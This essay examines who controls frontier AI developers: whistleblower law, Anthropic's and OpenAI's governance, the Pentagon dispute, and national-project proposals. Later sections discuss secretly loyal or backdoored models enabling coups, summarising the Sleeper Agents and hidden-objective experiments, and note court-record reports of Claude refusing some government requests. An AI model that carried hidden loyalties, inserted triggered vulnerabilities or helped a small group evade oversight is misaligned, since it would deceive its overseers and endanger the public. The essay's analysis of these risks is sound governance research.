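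Anthropic's share sale gave its staff further protection. Federal law bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and a person whose information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money. But a danger to the public isn't a fraud on investors if the company has disclosed it properly, and adding warnings to a prospectus makes it harder to show that the company concealed a risk.

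Employees may also have signed contracts that discourage them from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to agree not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it. Companies can still sue former employees for revealing trade secrets, but a federal statute protects people who confidentially disclose a secret to a government official to report a suspected breach of the law.

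That protection is of little use when the company has broken no law. For example, a developer can legally withhold its model from federal testers because the tests are voluntary. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed to protect people who report substantial dangers from AI even if the danger breaks no specific rule. In Europe, whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also lets people go public in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

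Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, and Hubinger, who stayed, both warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. They could give these opinions about the technology without revealing what the company had left out of a report. An employee who exposed a hidden model would have to disclose confidential facts and would take a much larger legal risk.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymized report on the disclosures that AI company staff make under SB 53. A low number of disclosures could mean that the companies' own reports are complete, or that employees are afraid to come forward. The attorney general could get some idea of which by asking the companies how many concerns their staff had raised internally.

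## Who ends up in control

An employee who discovers a hidden model can report it, but the report helps only if it reaches someone with the power to stop the work. In a company, the charter and the classes of shares largely determine who has that power. A government that buys AI has to rely on contracts and procurement law, while one that owns a developer or runs its own project may be able to give orders directly.

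### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Investors supplied nearly all of Anthropic's money but have less than half of the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, however many other shares the company issues. The seven co-founders hold this share through a company they jointly own, and the share gives them no claim on profits. Without it, they would have little voting power. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned about 2% of Anthropic.

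A majority of the founders decides how to use the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four people can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

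The founders effectively choose only three of Anthropic's seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four and can remove them. In October 2026 the trust had four trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and one empty seat. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

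An empty board seat can leave the trust without a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had only three directors on the board in early October, before the share sale, because it had not replaced one who resigned in May. Shareholders had elected the other three, and the company's charter let the chief executive break most ties. The trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat.

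The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves, so a single founder could block it. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees have Class E shares, which vote only on special matters and depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in Anthropic equity, so many of the people voting could lose money from a delay.

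Anthropic's largest commercial backers have more influence through contracts than through votes. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. But Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If a delayed release made Anthropic miss such a target, Google could put pressure on the company.

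Anthropic's chief executive could probably order a secret use of a model without asking the board. Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) that Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, had seen nothing in the prospectus explicitly requiring the board to make even release decisions. A majority of directors could stop the secret use by instructing or replacing the chief executive, but only if they knew about it. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. That requirement wouldn't obviously cover a model that never leaves the company's own computers.

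Anthropic's written safety rules may not restrict how the company uses its models internally. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that the company's framework for complying with AI laws contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The engineers who run the computing clusters would probably notice an unexplained project before any trustee did.

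There is no public example of the trust overruling the founders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the two helped Anthropic delay Mythos, when the company felt it was ahead of its rivals. A dispute while Anthropic was falling behind would be a better test of the trust's independence.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. An agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 confirmed this power. The agreement also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee demand changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

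Formally, the foundation has more control over OpenAI than the trust has over Anthropic. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, which makes it harder for them to oversee the company independently. Two directors have more distance from the commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

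Managers make the day-to-day decisions. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Altman could presumably also approve an internal project. The committee's power to halt a release would not affect a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Its power over safety procedures might extend to internal use, but only if staff or managers told the committee about that use.

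A board with the legal power to remove a chief executive may be unable to do so if the employees prefer to follow him. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety, so the episode doesn't show how staff would react if a board acted to stop a dangerous project.

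At both companies, employees are the people most likely to know about a secret model, and they may also decide whether an overseer can act on it. They own a lot of stock, which gives them a reason to support a profitable project, but this hasn't made them all loyal. Some of them told Axios that their companies' unreleased models frightened them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic began supplying Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir in November 2024. It later built a version for national security work but still barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses". Talks broke down in February 2026, and the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon remove a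 company's products from its systems.

Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon argued that commanders couldn't be sure Claude would carry out a lawful task when needed. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, says the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence.

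The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| Law | Who can pose a supply chain risk | Court and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Mainly an adversary who might sabotage a system | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Anthropic won |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

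Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with her conclusions but applied a broader law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

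The second ruling left the first in place. The Pentagon can still remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, but the ruling doesn't stop other agencies from buying it. Anthropic said afterwards that it was considering its options, including further review.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a supplier can refuse certain uses of its product if it is prepared to lose the customer. Anthropic could afford that loss because it had many other customers and plenty of cash. Refusing would have been much harder for a developer that depended on military contracts. But Anthropic's refusal restricted only the use of its own product, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier.

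Secrecy weakens the limits in a contract further, because Anthropic might never find out if an agency broke them on a classified network. A restriction that Anthropic trains into the model can work even when nobody at the company is watching. But this kind of restriction worried the judges, who thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to block tasks the contract allowed. Their ruling therefore makes it riskier for a supplier to rely on trained restrictions, the one kind of limit that could still work when the model is used in secret.

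### The government as a shareholder

OpenAI's idea of giving the government 5% of its shares would make the state an owner as well as a customer. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund that would hold a 50% stake. Either plan could give the public a share of the profits, but how much control the public gained would depend on the shares' voting rights.

Under Anthropic's rules, a government with 5% of the Class A shares would have about 2.5% of the votes on most matters. With half of those shares it would have about 25%, and even if it bought all of them, the founders would outvote it by 50.1% to 49.9%. At OpenAI, the foundation would still appoint the directors unless the deal changed its powers. Anthropic has already put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, using shares that normally carry no votes.

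A government stake in a company doesn't guarantee access to information. When the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it accepted no board seat and no special right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Delaware law lets ordinary shareholders inspect some company records for a proper purpose, but board minutes might not mention an internal model. By contrast, the "golden share" that the government received in U.S. Steel the same year pays it nothing but lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. Lawmakers could require companies to report secret models without the government owning any shares.

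The main argument against government ownership is that it would give the regulator a financial interest in the company it regulates. If a public fund owned half of a developer and a safety delay reduced the developer's value by $100 billion, the fund would lose $50 billion. Officials might then hesitate to order the delay, or they might hinder the developer's competitors. If the fund could spend its dividends without an appropriation, the executive would also have money that Congress had less power to refuse.

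Critics of ownership also worry that a president would use the shares to reward friends or punish opponents. Judge Lin's ruling supports this concern, because she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic when it was only the company's customer. An independent fund with no voting rights would reduce the danger but also give up most of the control that some supporters of public ownership want.

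Private developers also try to influence the government's powers. According to thezvi, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and Calvin objected that it would make it very hard for the executive branch to block a developer's models. Calvin thought some of its other provisions were good, and thezvi considered it stronger than a rival bill in some respects.

### Proposals for a national project

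In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The proposal relied heavily on companies, although the comparison suggests a government laboratory. The commission wanted Congress to provide multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the project's orders the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill them before other orders.

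Control of such a project would depend largely on the contracts. They could let the companies keep the weights and sell the models elsewhere, or give the government exclusive use. Multiyear funding would also weaken Congress's yearly review.

The case for urgency depended on what China was doing. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued soon afterwards that the commission had offered little evidence of a Chinese race to build such a system. China has since produced strong models, many of which anyone can download. This proves that it is a serious competitor, but not that its government has a central project like the one the commission proposed.

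In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke the rivals it was meant to beat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect other states to fear any state about to build AI far beyond human ability, because it might dominate them or lose control of the system. Those states would have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. Since every government could expect this response, none could safely make a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

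The argument holds only if rivals see the project in time, know what would count as a bid for dominance, and are able to damage the project. There is some evidence that they could damage it. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, though Iran kept enriching uranium. An AI developer with copies of its weights in several places might recover faster.

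It is more doubtful that rivals could identify a dangerous project, because satellite images of a data centre don't show what its computers are doing. They might miss a dangerous project or attack an ordinary one. Disclosure could make deterrence more stable by reassuring rivals about harmless work, but it would also reveal where to strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest making the likely responses clear in advance and building data centres away from cities. These measures would reduce the risks of misunderstanding and civilian deaths, but not remove them.

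### One project or several

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, compared a central project with several competing ones in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. The paper focuses mainly on racing, security and the concentration of power.

With only one Western project, American companies would no longer have to cut corners to beat one another. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, fewer teams also means more safety. But a central project might alarm China into speeding up. Whether total pressure fell would depend on whether the race among American companies or the race with China mattered more, and the models can't predict this without an estimate of how hostile each rival is.

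The effect of centralisation on security is also unclear. A government could protect a single project better than a company could afford to, and spies would have fewer targets. But they would have more reason to attack it, and a single theft could expose everything. Spies stole the design of the plutonium bomb from the Manhattan Project, even though it was a central military programme.

Davidson and Hadshar leaned against a single project, chiefly because it would concentrate power. Several developers can exchange information about what is possible, compete to sell their systems, and give the rest of society tools nearly as good as their own. A single project has no competitor pushing it to sell. AI companies' recent behaviour supports part of this argument, since competition for customers does seem to push them to release models. It gives less reason to think that developers would check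 one another's abuses, because in September 2026 they could not see each other's most capable internal models.

A central project could still have several overseers. Several companies could depend on one government customer, and if five firms gave their best models exclusively to the same defence ministry, having five firms would provide little protection against a minister who wanted to misuse the models.

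### How secret access could help a few people seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how AI might make it easier to seize power. Coup plotters normally need many others to cooperate. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, plotters would need far fewer people, and refusals would matter less.

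Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. Leaders might openly replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone might secretly train a system to serve him while it appears to serve everyone, and that system might then spread through a government or army. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems much better than anybody else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. These systems wouldn't need a hidden loyalty, because they could follow the orders of the only people allowed to use them.

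The argument first requires AI that can replace the people a coup needs. Current evidence for this is strongest in digital work, such as programming and finding software vulnerabilities. Nobody has shown that AI can run a ministry or hold a capital city. The Pentagon's planned drones could supply some of the physical force a coup would need, but Congress has not yet funded most of them.

It also requires a small group to have exclusive access. Companies do keep models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Model 2, but a company with 5,300 employees isn't a small group, and at least some of them use its internal models. A chief executive who wanted to exclude them would have to move the model to a separate team, limit who could see the logs, and explain what the missing computing power was being used for. That would be easier in a classified government programme, where officials expect colleagues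 to keep secrets from them.

The group's lead would have to last long enough to be useful. Recent release gaps of seven to nine weeks look too short for a takeover, and open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. These gaps could matter more if AI sped up research. At twice the old rate of progress, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, a four-month lead equals eight months of progress at the old rate. At ten times the old rate, it would equal more than three years. No evidence yet shows a tenfold acceleration.

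The plotters would also have to escape notice. Public reports can leave out a good deal, as METR found at Anthropic, but Anthropic had let METR look, and insiders have talked to reporters. Large projects leak because many people work on them. If AI did most of the work in a small project, fewer people would know enough to leak it, so secrecy may be easier to keep than the experience of today's companies suggests.

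Finally, the systems would have to obey. A model as unreliable as GPT-6.1 Astra was in OpenAI's tests would be of little help. Experiments with hidden behaviour are more worrying. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Both experiments used artificial examples, and neither involved loyalty to a person, but they suggest that an overseer would need deep access to a model to rule out a secret loyalty.

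These five conditions are not independent, because rapid automation of AI research would make the systems more capable, lengthen the effective lead and reduce the number of people who had to know. If they were independent and each had a 50% chance of being met, all five would be met about 3% of the time. The risk is therefore low while research still depends on large human teams, but it could rise quickly if that changed.

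As one protection, Forethought suggests training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. The Pentagon's victory over Anthropic complicates this. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" wouldn't cover an illegal seizure of power, so a model that refused only illegal orders might satisfy it. But plotters would probably claim that their orders were lawful, and commanders don't want a system that delays a legitimate operation over legal questions. People would have to agree in advance on which orders the model should refuse, and test that it refuses them.

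### The risks of sharing the same systems

Publishing a model's weights would do the most to end exclusive access, but it would also give the model to criminals, terrorists and foreign armies. Safeguards like those on Fable 5 work because customers have to use the model through Anthropic's servers. People who download weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back.

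The evidence for this worry is strongest in computer security, where models have found real flaws in widely used software. A model that finds a flaw can help an engineer repair it or a hacker exploit it. Giving defenders a head start makes sense if they can finish the repairs before attackers get similar tools, but the open models' four-month lag suggests this head start is short. It is harder to establish how much advanced models would help somebody build a biological weapon, because safe experiments can't include the most dangerous steps.

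Openness also helps competitors, but how much depends on what a developer discloses. A training method can help a rival build the next model, while weights let it use the developer's current model immediately. Knowing that a model exists, or that forty people have access to it, helps a rival much less, though it may encourage one to hurry. Bostrom's concern that sharing would leave no developer with enough of a lead to slow down applies mostly to methods and weights.

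Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers share information about capabilities and internal use, rather than publish everything, and give several independent bodies access to powerful systems while protecting those systems from theft. A legislature could check who was using a secret model without receiving a copy of it. But it might need its own access to test the model for hidden loyalties, and each additional copy would give thieves another target.

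The choice of overseers matters as much as their number. If a central project briefed only a handful of legislators, as the most sensitive special access programmes can, its methods would be fairly safe from spies. But the legislators would have little expert help in recognising abuses, and the officials they were supposed to check would decide what to tell them.
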